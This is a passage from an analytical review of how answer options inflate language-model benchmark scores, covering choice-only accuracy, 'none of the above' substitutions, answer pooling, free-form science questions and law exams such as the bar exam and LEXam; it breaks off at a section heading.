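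A model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal what caused its answer, so Balepur and colleagues treat it only as soft evidence. They did check it in some ways, for example by planting duplicate options and confirming that the models mentioned them. They argue that a high choice-only accuracy doesn't always mean that a benchmark is faulty, because reconstructing a question from its options and answering it takes skill. That is a fair defence of the models, but it matters less for predicting how they will do on free-form questions, which have no options.

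*Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* describes a multiple-choice test designed so that prior knowledge wouldn't help. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) had a physician invent an organ, the Glianorex, with its own hormones, diseases and diagnostic tests. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded the physician's notes into a textbook and wrote exam questions about it, for a total of 488 questions. Two physicians who had never seen the textbooks tried 100 of the questions and scored 27% each, where guessing gives 25%. The language models hadn't seen the textbooks either, but they averaged 63.8%.

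DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.1% on these questions, and 46.5% when given only the options. Nearly half of its advantage over guessing therefore came from the options alone. Its written reasoning included familiar exam tactics, such as preferring a very specific option when the others are generic. It also included the assumption that the invented diseases behaved like real autoimmune diseases, which was sometimes right and often wrong.

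The physicians' scores make the result look stronger than it is. Language models wrote the textbooks, the correct answers and the distractors, so other language models may have assigned high probability to the same inventions. An exam written by people probably contains fewer clues to the answers. The experiment shows that a model can score far above chance on realistic-looking medical questions without having learned any of the facts being tested, but not how much of a model's score on a real medical exam comes about in the same way.

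### Working backwards from the options

As the FreeMedQA experiments showed, most of the help comes from having the question and the options together.

Some of it needs no test-taking tricks at all. Take the question "Which real number satisfies x³ − x = 13.125?" with the options 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. A model can put each option into the equation:

- 1.5³ − 1.5 = 1.875
- 2.5³ − 2.5 = 13.125
- 3.5³ − 3.5 = 39.375
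- 4.5³ − 4.5 = 86.625

The answer is 2.5. Without the options, the model has to solve a cubic equation or search for the number. In earlier tests, Raman's group had seen models raise their multiple-choice scores by substituting options this way, a method the group called "plug-and-chug".

A model can also use the options to detect its mistakes. Chandak and colleagues found that models usually begin a multiple-choice question by solving it as if it were free-form. If their answer isn't on the list, they try again or go through the options one by one. Suppose a model solves 60% of problems on the first attempt, three quarters of its wrong answers are missing from the list, and a second attempt succeeds 60% of the time. Its score would rise from 60% to 60 + 40 × 0.75 × 0.6 = 78%, even without guessing or using cues in the wording.

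Raman and colleagues tried to measure how much this sort of help is worth. They tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, changing what the model could see and when it could reason:

| Format | What the model sees | When it reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Options only | The options | After seeing them |
| Free-form | The question | With no options at any point |
| Options first | The question and the options together | After seeing both |
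| Reasoning first | The question, and the options later | Before seeing the options; then it gives only a letter |
| None of the above | Any format with options, with "none of the above" in place of one of them | As in that format |

They report that models with more than about 50 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) scored 30 to 40 points higher with options first than in free form. That range can't hold for every large model, because OpenAI's o3 scored 77% in free form and so could gain at most 23 points. But nearly every model scored higher with options than its free-form score plus blind guessing would predict, meaning its excess E was positive.

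Picking the option nearest to the free-form answer explained only about 23% of the questions that reasoning models got right with options and wrong without them. For example, a model that calculates 4.1 can pick 4 from the options 2, 4, 6 and 8 and get credit despite a small error.

Strict grading may explain some of the remaining gap. A program marked the free-form answers. Raman and colleagues left out questions whose reference answer the program couldn't read, but it could still reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form or with more digits than the reference answer. The 30 to 40 points therefore probably overestimate what the options contribute.

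The reasoning-first format gets around the grading problem, because the model's final response is a letter. To compare it with the options-first format, Raman and colleagues calculated

(options first − options only) − (reasoning first − 1/k),

where each name stands for the accuracy in that format. The first bracket takes away what the model could get from the options alone, and the second takes away blind guessing. They also counted a question as correct under reasoning first if the model had got it right in free form, so that trouble matching an answer to a letter wouldn't lower the score. All but one of the models in this comparison still came out above zero. With the same questions and the same options, models did better when they could think about the options.

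Raman and colleagues conclude that multiple choice remains a good proxy for performance in real use if the model does all its reasoning before it sees the options. This advice is useful for models that can then answer with a single letter, but most reasoning models can't. They start reasoning again when the options appear, and in this experiment they did better that way than when they saw the options from the start. Researchers could switch off the Qwen3 models' reasoning after the options appeared, and these models gained more from seeing the options before reasoning than any of the non-reasoning models did.

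### Removing the correct option

Replacing the correct answer with "none of the above" lowered scores more than any other change that Lasik and colleagues made to the Polish medical exams. This replacement removes the option that a model could otherwise recognise.

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, made the same change to 13,346 MMLU questions and to 950 questions at university entrance level that nobody had ever published. Accuracy fell by an average of 57% of its original value on MMLU and 50% on the private questions. For the English versions, five of the models scored as follows:

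| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, replaced | Private questions, original | Private questions, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 92% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 60% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 85% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 87% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 72% | 14% |

Sánchez Salido and colleagues interpret the drops in score as a sign that models recall answers instead of reasoning, and the smaller drops on the private questions as a sign that MMLU was in the models' training data. Both interpretations are possible. But some of the private questions seem to have had three options instead of four, and having fewer options to reject may also explain the smaller drops.

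The 9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo is hard to interpret as a measure of reasoning. Blind guessing would score 25%, so the model must have been avoiding "none of the others". Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest this is because exam writers often include that option but it is seldom correct. Models can also choose such an option too often. When Raman and colleagues showed models only the options, including "none of the above", reasoning models chose it 56% of the time, although it was correct in 25% of cases. In their written reasoning, the models often treated the question as a trick.

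Replacing the correct option can also spoil a question. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed 100 questions from MedQA and asked a clinician to confirm that "none of the other answers" was now correct. Only 68 questions were used in the test. The paper doesn't explain what was wrong with the other 32. A likely reason is that many medical questions ask for the best next step, and once the best option is removed, the second best may be a good answer. Sánchez Salido's group filtered out some unsuitable questions but had no expert check the rest, so some of the errors they counted may have been sensible choices.

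On the 68 checked questions, all six models scored lower. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84%, o3-mini from 96% to 79%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 81% to 43%. These numbers are rough because there were so few questions, and the 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's 9-point drop runs from 3 to 19 points.

A model can answer the original question by finding one option more convincing than the others, but to answer the changed one it has to be confident that three plausible options are all wrong, which would be harder for a doctor too. Bedi and colleagues therefore expect too much when they argue that a model which truly reasons should keep its score because the medicine in the question hasn't changed. Nobody gave the changed questions to doctors, so we can't compare the models' drop in score with a human one. The result does show that these models often needed the correct option in front of them.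 Raman and colleagues found the same when "none of the above" replaced the right answer. DeepSeek R1 70B chose "none of the above" only 58% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong option. It rarely chose "none of the above" when a correct option was available, so it wasn't simply attracted to that phrase.

An experiment by Chandak and colleagues suggests that scores on these changed questions can't stand in for free-form scores, at least for individual questions. For each maths problem, they showed Qwen2.5-7B the options one at a time and gave credit only if it accepted the correct one and rejected all the others, which is much the same task as ruling out a whole list. The model got about 50% right, close to its free-form accuracy of about 52%, but the problems it got right were often different. The two sets of results had an agreement score of only 0.43, where 0 is the agreement expected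 by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Mixing the options of several questions

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) introduces answer pooling, which makes elimination harder without deleting the correct answer or requiring any new text. The options from several questions on the same text or topic are put into one shuffled list. The model must match each question with its answer and may use each option only once.

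Here is a made-up group of five questions about the end of the Cold War:

| Question | Correct answer | Distractors |
|---|---|---|
| When did Mikhail Gorbachev become Soviet leader? | 1985 | 1957, 1964, 1977 |
| When did the Chernobyl accident happen? | 1986 | 1959, 1970, 1994 |
| When did the Berlin Wall fall? | 1989 | 1949, 1961, 1975 |
| When did Germany reunify? | 1990 | 1955, 1972, 1999 |
| When did the Soviet Union dissolve? | 1991 | 1953, 1968, 1979 |

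Someone who knows only that all five events happened between 1985 and 1991 gets every multiple-choice question right, because each question has just one option from those years. The pooled version puts all 20 years in one list. This person can still discard the 15 distractors, but has to guess which of the five remaining years goes with which event. On average they get one right, so their score falls from 100% to 20%. Someone who knows the dates gets 100% on both versions. The elimination credit is the accuracy lost to pooling, which is 80 percentage points for the first person and zero for the second.

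Pooling also makes it much harder to get a whole group right by luck. With five ordinary four-option questions, the probability is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand. With the options pooled, there are 20 choices for the first question, 19 for the second, and so on, so the probability is 1/(20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16), or about one in 1.9 million. For N questions and M pooled options, it is (M − N)!/M!.

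Eltahir and colleagues pooled eight benchmarks and tested eighteen models, and every model lost accuracy on every benchmark it took. Their main example is QuALITY, which asks questions about long articles. They first removed every question that at least two of three models could answer without the article, which was half of them. Guessing would have removed only about 16%. They then formed 300 groups of five questions from the rest. The last column of the table gives the results of a control in which they replaced every distractor with a correct answer from some other group:

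| Model | Multiple choice | Pooled | Elimination credit (points) | Unrelated options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5% | 92.3% | 3.2 | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 91.6% | 87.3% | 4.3 | 97.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.7% | 69.0% | 13.7 | 90.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.6% | 56.2% | 20.4 | 85.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.1% | 58.3% | 14.8 | 85.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.2% | 47.4% | 23.8 | 80.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4% | 46.7% | 23.7 | 76.1% |

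The elimination credit ranged from about 3 points for the best model to about 24 for the weakest, although in Raman and colleagues' tests reasoning models tended to gain more from options than weaker ones. Because the credit was uneven, pooling nearly doubled the gap between the best and worst models, from 25 points to 46. It also changed some rankings, moving gpt-oss-120b from ahead of Gemma 3 12B to behind it.

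A pooled question is longer and more complicated than an ordinary one, which might lower scores by itself. In the control with unrelated options, the prompt had the same form and number of options as a pooled question, and every text model did at least as well as in multiple choice. So the layout alone does little to lower scores. But the unrelated options came from questions about other articles and are easy to dismiss, so the control doesn't show whether models struggle to keep track of 20 plausible options.

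There is some sign that the weaker models gain points from seeing only a question's own four options. When the options of five questions were pooled, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen2.5-7B each lost about 24 points. Every model still took at least 82% of its answers from the question's own four options, so answers borrowed from other questions can explain at most 18 of those points. At least 6 points must come from questions that the model got right in multiple choice but then answered with one of the original distractors. Those errors look more like an effect of answering five questions at once, especially since Eltahir and colleagues had switched off the models' reasoning or set it as low as possible. A few of the pooled questions may also have had a second correct answer, as the screening flagged 7.5% of them. The weakest models therefore probably gain somewhat less than 24 points from seeing only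 the four options.

Eltahir and colleagues also combined pooling with removing answers. They deleted two of the five correct answers from each QuALITY group and told the models that they could reply "none". Gemini 3.8 Flash gave an answer to 17% of the questions that no longer had one, and seven of the eight models with freely downloadable weights answered between 87% and 100% of them. In ordinary multiple choice with "none of these" printed as an option, no model answered more than 56%. Models detect a missing answer much more often when one of the options suggests that it might be missing, a hint that free-form questions rarely include.

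A high pooled score still doesn't mean that a model could have produced the answers by itself, because the correct answer to each question is among the options.

### Why more distractors don't reliably help

When models do too well on a benchmark, its makers usually add more distractors or harder ones. MMLU-Pro increased the number of options from MMLU's four to ten, which cut the chance level from 25% to 10%. But the model that Chandak and colleagues had trained on options alone scored slightly higher on MMLU-Pro (41%) than on MMLU (39%).

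The researchers attribute the MMLU-Pro result to the way the new distractors were made. GPT-4 Turbo wrote them, and text from a language model can differ in small ways from text by exam writers. If the trained model could recognise the six added distractors, it would be left with the original four options, on which it already scored 39%. This can only be a rough explanation, because MMLU-Pro also dropped many of the easier questions. Still, other benchmarks with model-written options fit the pattern. When a language model wrote both the questions and the options for an imitation of MMLU, the trained model reached 61%. HellaSwag, where people wrote the correct answers and a model wrote the distractors, had the highest choice-only accuracy of the benchmarks in the 2024 study by Balepur and colleagues.

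Filtering out the worst questions doesn't necessarily work either. Researchers built GoldenSwag from the HellaSwag questions that seemed least affected by these problems, and untrained models did score lower on it when given only the options. But the trained model scored 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on HellaSwag. The filter removed the cues that untrained models used but left others in place.

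Raman and colleagues got a more favourable result for MMLU-Pro, using the same scale from chance to 100% but models with no special training on the options. Most models benefited less from MMLU-Pro's options than from MMLU's. However, two Mistral models did better on MMLU-Pro's options, and reasoning models benefited more from MMLU-Pro's options than non-reasoning models did from MMLU's. The two studies don't really conflict, because ten options can be harder for an ordinary model to exploit while still containing more clues for a model trained to find them.

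Pooling avoids part of this problem because many of the wrong options for one question are correct answers to another and come from the same writers. But it needs enough plausible options. When Eltahir and colleagues pooled only three of the nine wrong options from each MMMU-Pro question, the task became easier than the original ten-option question.

Perfect distractors would keep a model from recognising the answer by its wording or ruling out the other options too easily, but the model could still check each option. For example, a model that can't solve x³ − x = 13.125 can substitute each option into the equation, and having ten options instead of four only adds six more numbers to try.

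## Graduate-level science questions asked without options

The medical results don't show how much of the format gap comes from questions that nobody could fairly answer without the options. In graduate-level science, Chandak and colleagues removed such questions by hand before measuring the drop in scores, and the models still did much worse without options.

The questions came from two benchmarks, GPQA and MMLU-Pro. David Rein and colleagues released GPQA in November 2023, with 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry that were meant to be hard to answer with a web search. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts got 34% right, even with unrestricted web access and over half an hour per question on average. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the field got 65%. GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 questions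 that two experts answered correctly and most non-experts did not. GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out, and OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 96.0% for the new model on the Diamond questions. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions and also covers subjects such as law, history and psychology.

### Choosing questions that work without options

Two of the researchers read all 198 GPQA Diamond questions. They rated each one from 1 to 5 on whether it was specific enough to answer without options and on whether it had only one correct answer, then discussed the ratings they disagreed on. A question needed at least 4 on both scales to qualify, and 126 questions did.

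MMLU-Pro was too large to check by hand in full, so DeepSeek V3 first screened out questions that obviously needed their options, such as "Which of the following options is correct?", which left about 5,500. The researchers drew 800 of these, balanced across subjects, and kept 493 after human review. Reviewers therefore rejected 38% of the MMLU-Pro sample even after this screening, compared with 36% of GPQA Diamond.

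This filter changes what the benchmark covers. Questions in physics, chemistry, engineering and mathematics tend to pass because their answers are often numbers, while far fewer questions in law, psychology and history pass. The free-form version of MMLU-Pro is more of a test of calculation and definite facts than the original, and its results don't show how models would do on the subjects the filter mostly removed. The two researchers also weren't experts in every field, and they acknowledge that some of their individual ratings may be wrong.

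The GPQA-General benchmark in *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) is a free-form rewrite of GPQA Diamond that keeps questions with several correct answers. In one question, any energy well above 10⁻⁷ electronvolts is correct, but only one of the printed options, 10⁻⁴, is that large. A grader using 10⁻⁴ as the reference answer would wrongly reject 10⁻³. GPT-4o therefore extracted the criterion for a correct answer from the question's explanation, and graders use that instead. This method depends on GPT-4o getting each criterion right.

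### What models lost in 2025

Chandak and colleagues tested 17 models on the filtered questions. On GPQA Diamond, removing the options lowered accuracy by over 20 points across models, and the best models scored 60%. If a model that scored 60% without options guessed blindly among four options on the other 40% of questions, its score would rise to 70%. Guessing therefore explains only 10 points of the difference, which leaves at least 10 unexplained. Vague questions are unlikely to account for the rest, because the questions had been filtered.

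On MMLU-Pro, the researchers report that even Alibaba's Qwen3 models with about 8 billion parameters seemed close to the ceiling when given options. Without options, the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, got only around 60%. Guessing explains less of the gap here, because a model that can answer 60% of the questions would gain only 4 points by guessing among ten options on the rest.

One MMLU-Pro question shows how options can rescue a model from a mistake. It asks for the total change in entropy when 14 grams of nitrogen gas doubles in volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. Google's Gemma 3 27B, given only the question, used the standard formula for the gas:

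ΔS = nR ln(V₂/V₁) = 0.5 × 8.314 × ln 2 ≈ 2.88 J/K.

This is the right formula for the gas alone, but the question is about the total entropy change of the gas and its surroundings. In a reversible expansion, the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains, so the total change is zero. Gemma calculated only the gas's change and, after a small arithmetic error, gave 2.89 J/K as its final answer.

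The multiple-choice version lists −4.8, 2.3, −1.0, 1.5, 3.2, −2.3, 0, 5.0, 4.1 and −3.5. Gemma began that version with the same formula. But 2.89 isn't on the list, which gives a model that calculates it a reason to reread the question, and seeing the zero may then lead it to consider the surroundings. The zero is also the only option without a unit, which makes it easy to pick for a reason unrelated to the science.

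Some models also changed rank in free form. On GPQA Diamond, Microsoft's WizardLM 2 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout fell a long way. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 27B fell, as did R1-Distill Llama 70B, a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up. Chandak and colleagues suggest that companies train these three mainly for conversation, where nobody supplies options, which is plausible but which they didn't test. Small changes in rank mean little, because with 126 questions a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way.

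They also argue that the filter may matter less for rankings, since unanswerable questions only add noise. Their own results give some reason to doubt this, because Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B dropped considerably on the unfiltered MMLU-Pro questions but not on the filtered ones. Vague questions may favour models that happen to give the kind of answer the question writer wanted.

### The gap on 2026 models

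All of those models date from 2025 or earlier. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, removed the options from GPQA Diamond questions and gave them to 18 newer models. Eleven of these had also been tested on the multiple-choice version. Without the options, their average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and the best score fell from 91% to 77%.

The gap between scores with and without options is now about 15 points, and the best free-form score is 17 points higher than in 2025. If models guessed at random among the four options whenever they couldn't answer a question unaided, their average score with options would be 51 + 49/4 = 63%, which leaves only 3 of the 15 points unexplained. The same calculation for the best scores gives 83% and leaves 8 points unexplained. On average, these models gained little more from the options than random guessing would provide, although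 the strongest may have gained more.

The comparison with 2025 is rough because Chen used different questions and graders. Five language models graded each answer by majority vote, and none of them graded its own answers. Only 79 of the 130 questions had a usable answer from all 18 models. The excluded questions were harder, so the scores are probably too high in both formats.

Chen also doesn't mention filtering out vague questions, and leaving them in would make the free-form scores too low. Yet the best model scored 77%, while only 64% of GPQA Diamond questions passed the 2025 filter. If a similar share of the 79 questions are vague, this model must have given the intended answer to at least a third of the vague ones. Two careful readers can consider a question too vague even when one answer is clearly the most likely.

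The study focuses mainly on questions that every model gets wrong. There were almost none with options and 10 of 79 without. Luck would produce much of this pattern, although Chen calls it decisive evidence that models fail together because a task is open-ended. If 18 models guess blindly and independently among four options, the probability that all of them miss is 0.75¹⁸, or about 0.6%, so multiple choice can hide a question that no model can solve. The count of 10 also depends on the grading, rising to 19 if all the graders must accept an answer and falling to 3 if one is enough.

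*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) reports a larger gap on 670 problems in atmospheric science. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 94.5% correctly when given four options. When the options were hidden and the model had to write a program to compute the answer, it scored 61.9%, even though any result within 20% of the reference answer counted as correct. Blind guessing explains about 10 points of this 33-point gap.

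Faulty reference answers explain some of the rest. The problems come from 67 templates, and an audit flagged 19 of them. Leaving these out raised the tested models' scores by 6 to 18 points without options but by only 2 to 6 points with them. When the reference answer is wrong, a model that calculates the correct value gets no credit without options, but with options it can earn credit by choosing the nearest one. The faulty templates could so account for at most 16 points of a model's gap, about half of Gemini's. The free-form version also required a working program, so some failures may be programming errors.

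Outside science, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found a gap close to Chen's. Six models correctly answered 87% of questions about recent news when given five options and about 71% when given none.

### Short answers and research problems

Scores of 96% leave little room for GPQA Diamond to separate the best models, so developers have turned to harder tests. Most of these both drop the options and change the questions, so it is hard to tell which change caused a lower score.

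OpenAI's *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has two parts, both free-form. The paper describes the Olympiad problems as being at the level of international science competitions. Former medallists and national coaches wrote them, and each has a short answer: a number, an expression or a phrase. Scientists wrote the Research problems, which resemble parts of a real project and should take a researcher at least three to five hours. One problem is to analyse how changing certain nitrogen atoms in a dye molecule affects its electronic structure, spectrum and reactivity. A model grades each Research response against a ten-point rubric, and at least seven points count as a success.

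GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the Olympiad part and 25% on the Research part. Neither part has answer options, so options can't explain any of this 52-point difference, but the scoring rule might explain some of it. Suppose a rubric has ten one-point items, and a model has an independent 54% chance of earning each one. It would reach seven points about 25% of the time. A 25% success rate could therefore come from a model that earns just over half the points on average, or from one that solves a quarter of the problems completely and fails the rest.

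OpenAI also tested draft questions on its own models and changed or discarded those the models did well on. Wang and colleagues expect this to make the benchmark harder for OpenAI's models than for others. Because of this selection, the scores also don't measure the share of all olympiad or research problems a model can solve. No scientists took the test, so there is no human score for comparison.

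Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions from many fields, mixes multiple-choice and free-form questions. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini got 13.4% of the text-only questions right, the best result among eight models in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). By September 2026, according to OpenAI, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 65.0% and GPT-6 Astra 57.2%, both with tools. These scores combine both formats, so they don't measure the difference between them.

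Guessing on the multiple-choice questions probably doesn't raise the total score much. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) counts 178 text-only physics questions in the benchmark, of which 144 require an exact answer. If the other 34 are multiple-choice with at least four options, and other subjects have a similar mix, blind guessing would add at most about 2 points to a score like GPT-6 Astra's. The required answer format can matter more. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that the model of the same name scored 6 to 7 points higher when asked to put its final answer in a box instead of using the official response format.

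Some of the exact-answer questions have the same defect as those Chandak's team filtered out. One, about metal fatigue, requires assuming a maximum number of loading cycles. The reference answer is based on 10⁷, but 10⁶ is equally standard, and a model that uses it gets no credit. A list of options would probably have shown which value the question writer intended.

The table sets these comparisons side by side:

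| Comparison | What changes | First score | Second score | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, average of 11 models | Options removed | 66% | 51% | 15 |
| Atmospheric science, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Options removed, program required | 94.5% | 61.9% | 33 |
| GPQA to FrontierScience Olympiad, GPT-5.2 | Options removed, different questions | 92% | 77% | 15 |
| FrontierScience Olympiad to Research, GPT-5.2 | Longer tasks, rubric scoring | 77% | 25% | 52 |
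| GPQA Diamond to Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-6 Astra | Different questions, fewer with options, tools allowed | 96.0% | 57.2% | 39 |

Only the first row comes close to isolating the effect of the options. The third row's identical 15-point difference is a coincidence, because the Olympiad problems are new and OpenAI selected them partly for being hard for its models. Someone could measure the effect of format by giving the same models the Olympiad problems with and without plausible options. *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark of materials research problems, similarly compares matched problems before drawing conclusions about physical scale, because its answer formats vary with the scale of the problem.

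Longer tasks don't always produce lower scores, either. Terminal-Bench-Science consists of 70 workflows from scientists' own research, which a model has to carry out on a computer. When the benchmark launched, the best model, Claude Opus 5, completed 30.0%. GPT-6 Astra has since completed 64.6%, which is higher than its score on the mostly short questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Even these research tasks have results that someone knew in advance. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) makes the same point about FrontierScience and similar tests, and uses problems whose answers nobody knows yet.

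## Law exams with options and with essays

Few law questions make sense without their options. When Chandak and colleagues kept only the MMLU-Pro questions that could be understood without them, they dropped most of the law questions. But many professional exams have multiple-choice questions in one part and essays in another. Results on these exams show how well models do in each format, although the questions in the two parts differ.

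### GPT-4's bar exam score

The Uniform Bar Exam, which most American states use to license lawyers, has two halves worth 200 points each. One half consists of 200 multiple-choice questions, and the other is written. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* reports that essays count for 30% of the total score and a performance test, a longer practical writing task, counts for 20%.

In March 2023, *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2023) reported GPT-4's results on the whole exam. The model answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, according to the ABA Journal, and averaged 4.2 out of 6 on the written tasks. On the exam's scale, these results were worth 158 points for multiple choice and 140 for writing. The total of 298 was well above the usual pass mark of 270, and OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored around the top 10% of test-takers.

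Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, argued that the ranking was too high. It matched a conversion chart for a February exam in Illinois, and most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. Martínez estimated where the same scores would rank in three other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
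| Everyone taking the July exam | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
| People taking it for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

These estimates are mostly sound. The examiners scale the written half to have about the same average and spread as the multiple-choice half, and first-time candidates average 143.8. GPT-4 was therefore 14 points above their average on multiple choice and 4 points below it on writing. Martínez's tables imply a standard deviation of about 18 points, which does put those scores at the 79th and 42nd percentiles. The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile among people who passed, not the 45th, but Martínez's conversion table lists the 48th for a score of 300.

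Martínez's estimate that GPT-4's writing ranks at the 15th percentile among people who passed is probably too low. Martínez assumed that everyone who passed had scored at least 135 on each half, but good multiple-choice answers can make up for weak essays. If scores on the two halves have a correlation of 0.7 (an illustrative figure), GPT-4's writing would rank at about the 20th percentile.

The essay score is less certain than the multiple-choice score, which Martínez reproduced almost exactly in 50 new runs. Katz's team graded the essays without the official rubric or the training that bar examiners get. They compared GPT-4's answers with sample "good" answers from Maryland, whose own scores are unknown. Martínez suspects that the true score was lower, partly because GPT-4 did poorly on other writing exams. But independent lawyers who graded blinded samples gave the same or higher marks,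 so the reported score could be too high or too low. A 9-point drop would move GPT-4's writing from the 42nd percentile of first-time candidates to the 24th. The original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion about the overall ranking, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

GPT-4 ranked at the 79th percentile against human candidates when choosing answers, but at the 42nd when writing them. This drop isn't a measure of the format gap, because percentiles compare GPT-4 with people and the two halves of the exam test different things. But the human candidates could also guess and eliminate options, so the comparison already accounts for much of that help.

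Researchers also tend to skip the essays. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a study of how to train models for the same exam, used only the multiple-choice half because expert grading of the essays would have cost too much.

### How LEXam builds its options

*LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 2,841 open questions and 4,696 multiple-choice questions, in German and English, from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich. The exams covered 116 courses between 2016 and 2023. The abstract of *LEXam* for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, describes an earlier version with 2,045 multiple-choice questions.

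Most of the multiple-choice questions never appeared in an exam. The exams contained only 398, along with 363 true/false questions. Fan and colleagues broke these up into separate statements, then built new questions from two to five statements each. The options are combinations of statements. Here is a made-up example:

Which of these statements about Switzerland are correct?

- i. The Federal Council has seven members.
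- ii. Voters elect the Federal Council directly.
- iii. The National Council has 200 members.
- iv. The Council of States has 100 members.
- v. Parliament has two chambers.

(A) i, iii and v (B) i, ii and iii (C) iii, iv and v (D) ii and iv

The answer is A. Every wrong option includes ii or iv, so someone who knows that those two statements are false can find the answer without knowing anything about the other three.

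Five statements can be true or false in 2⁵ = 32 combinations, including the one in which none is true. A four-option question shows the correct combination and three of the 31 wrong ones, chosen at random. A person who knows whether two of the statements are true and guesses among the remaining options would be right about 70% of the time on average. A 32-option question lists every combination, so the options provide no information about the answer. The same person could rule out all but eight options and would be right 12.5% of the time.

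### Changing only the number of options

Fan and colleagues gave seven models 385 five-statement questions with 4, 8, 16 and 32 options, keeping the stems and statements the same. The last two columns of the table correct the scores for chance, so 0% is the score expected from blind guessing and 100% is a perfect score.

| Model | 4 options | 8 | 16 | 32 | 4 options, corrected | 32 options, corrected |
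|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 51.6% | 45.2% | 35.6% | 58% | 34% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.9% | 48.6% | 40.4% | 33.0% | 48% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.6% | 36.1% | 28.9% | 16.0% | 45% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.0% | 42.3% | 33.2% | 26.3% | 44% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.5% | 44.1% | 36.9% | 24.9% | 43% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 53.7% | 36.4% | 22.6% | 21.8% | 38% | 19% |
| o3-mini | 50.0% | 33.5% | 24.5% | 17.0% | 33% | 14% |

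Gemini 2.5 Pro's corrected score fell from 58% to 34%. Blind guessing doesn't explain the drop, because the corrected scores would have stayed level if the models had guessed blindly whenever they didn't know the answer. Fan and colleagues suggest that the models guess and rely on spurious signals.

A simpler explanation is that short lists correct the models' mistakes. Suppose a model judges each statement correctly 81.3% of the time, independently of the others. It gets all five right 0.813⁵ = 35.5% of the time, which is almost exactly Gemini's score with 32 options. With fewer options, suppose it picks the listed combination closest to its own judgements, choosing at random between ties. If it misjudges one statement, its own combination will usually be missing from a four-option list, and the correct one will often be the closest match. This model would score 71% with four options, 56%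 with eight and 44% with 16, close to Gemini's 69%, 52% and 45%.

The same calculation, starting from each model's score with 32 options, predicts that the seven models would average 61% with four options. They actually averaged 58%. Only DeepSeek-V3 beat its prediction, scoring 59% against a predicted 52%, so it may have had extra trouble with the long list. For the other models, the drop in scores from four options to 32 is about what one would expect if they knew the same amount of law in both cases and got less help from the longer list.

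### Options that can be answered alone

LEXam's options can't help a model that hasn't seen the question, because options like "i and iii" refer to statements in the question. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, confirmed that accuracy on LEXam was at chance when only the options were shown.

The same study found a very different result for 11,990 four-option questions that Ukraine publishes for candidates to become appeal court judges. One asks what a person under 14 may do independently. The correct option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and a distractor is "perform various everyday transactions". Only the correct option uses the wording of the Civil Code, so anyone who knows the code can tell them apart without reading the question.

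Ovcharov removed every question that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer from the options alone, which left 8,128. GPT-5.6 still got 51.5% of these right without seeing the question, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 49.3%. When GPT-5.6 was also given the question, it scored 95.8% on a sample of 400.

The questions have been public since 2024, so the models might have memorized them. To check, Ovcharov hid one distractor per question and asked the models to supply it. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact wording in 8.6% of cases, so it had probably seen some of the questions. But it was no better at answering those questions from the options alone. Recognising real legal language therefore seems a better explanation for how models answer without the question than remembering the exam. That takes legal knowledge, but clients describe their problems without listing possible answers that include a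 sentence from the Civil Code.

### Why the essay scores can't be subtracted

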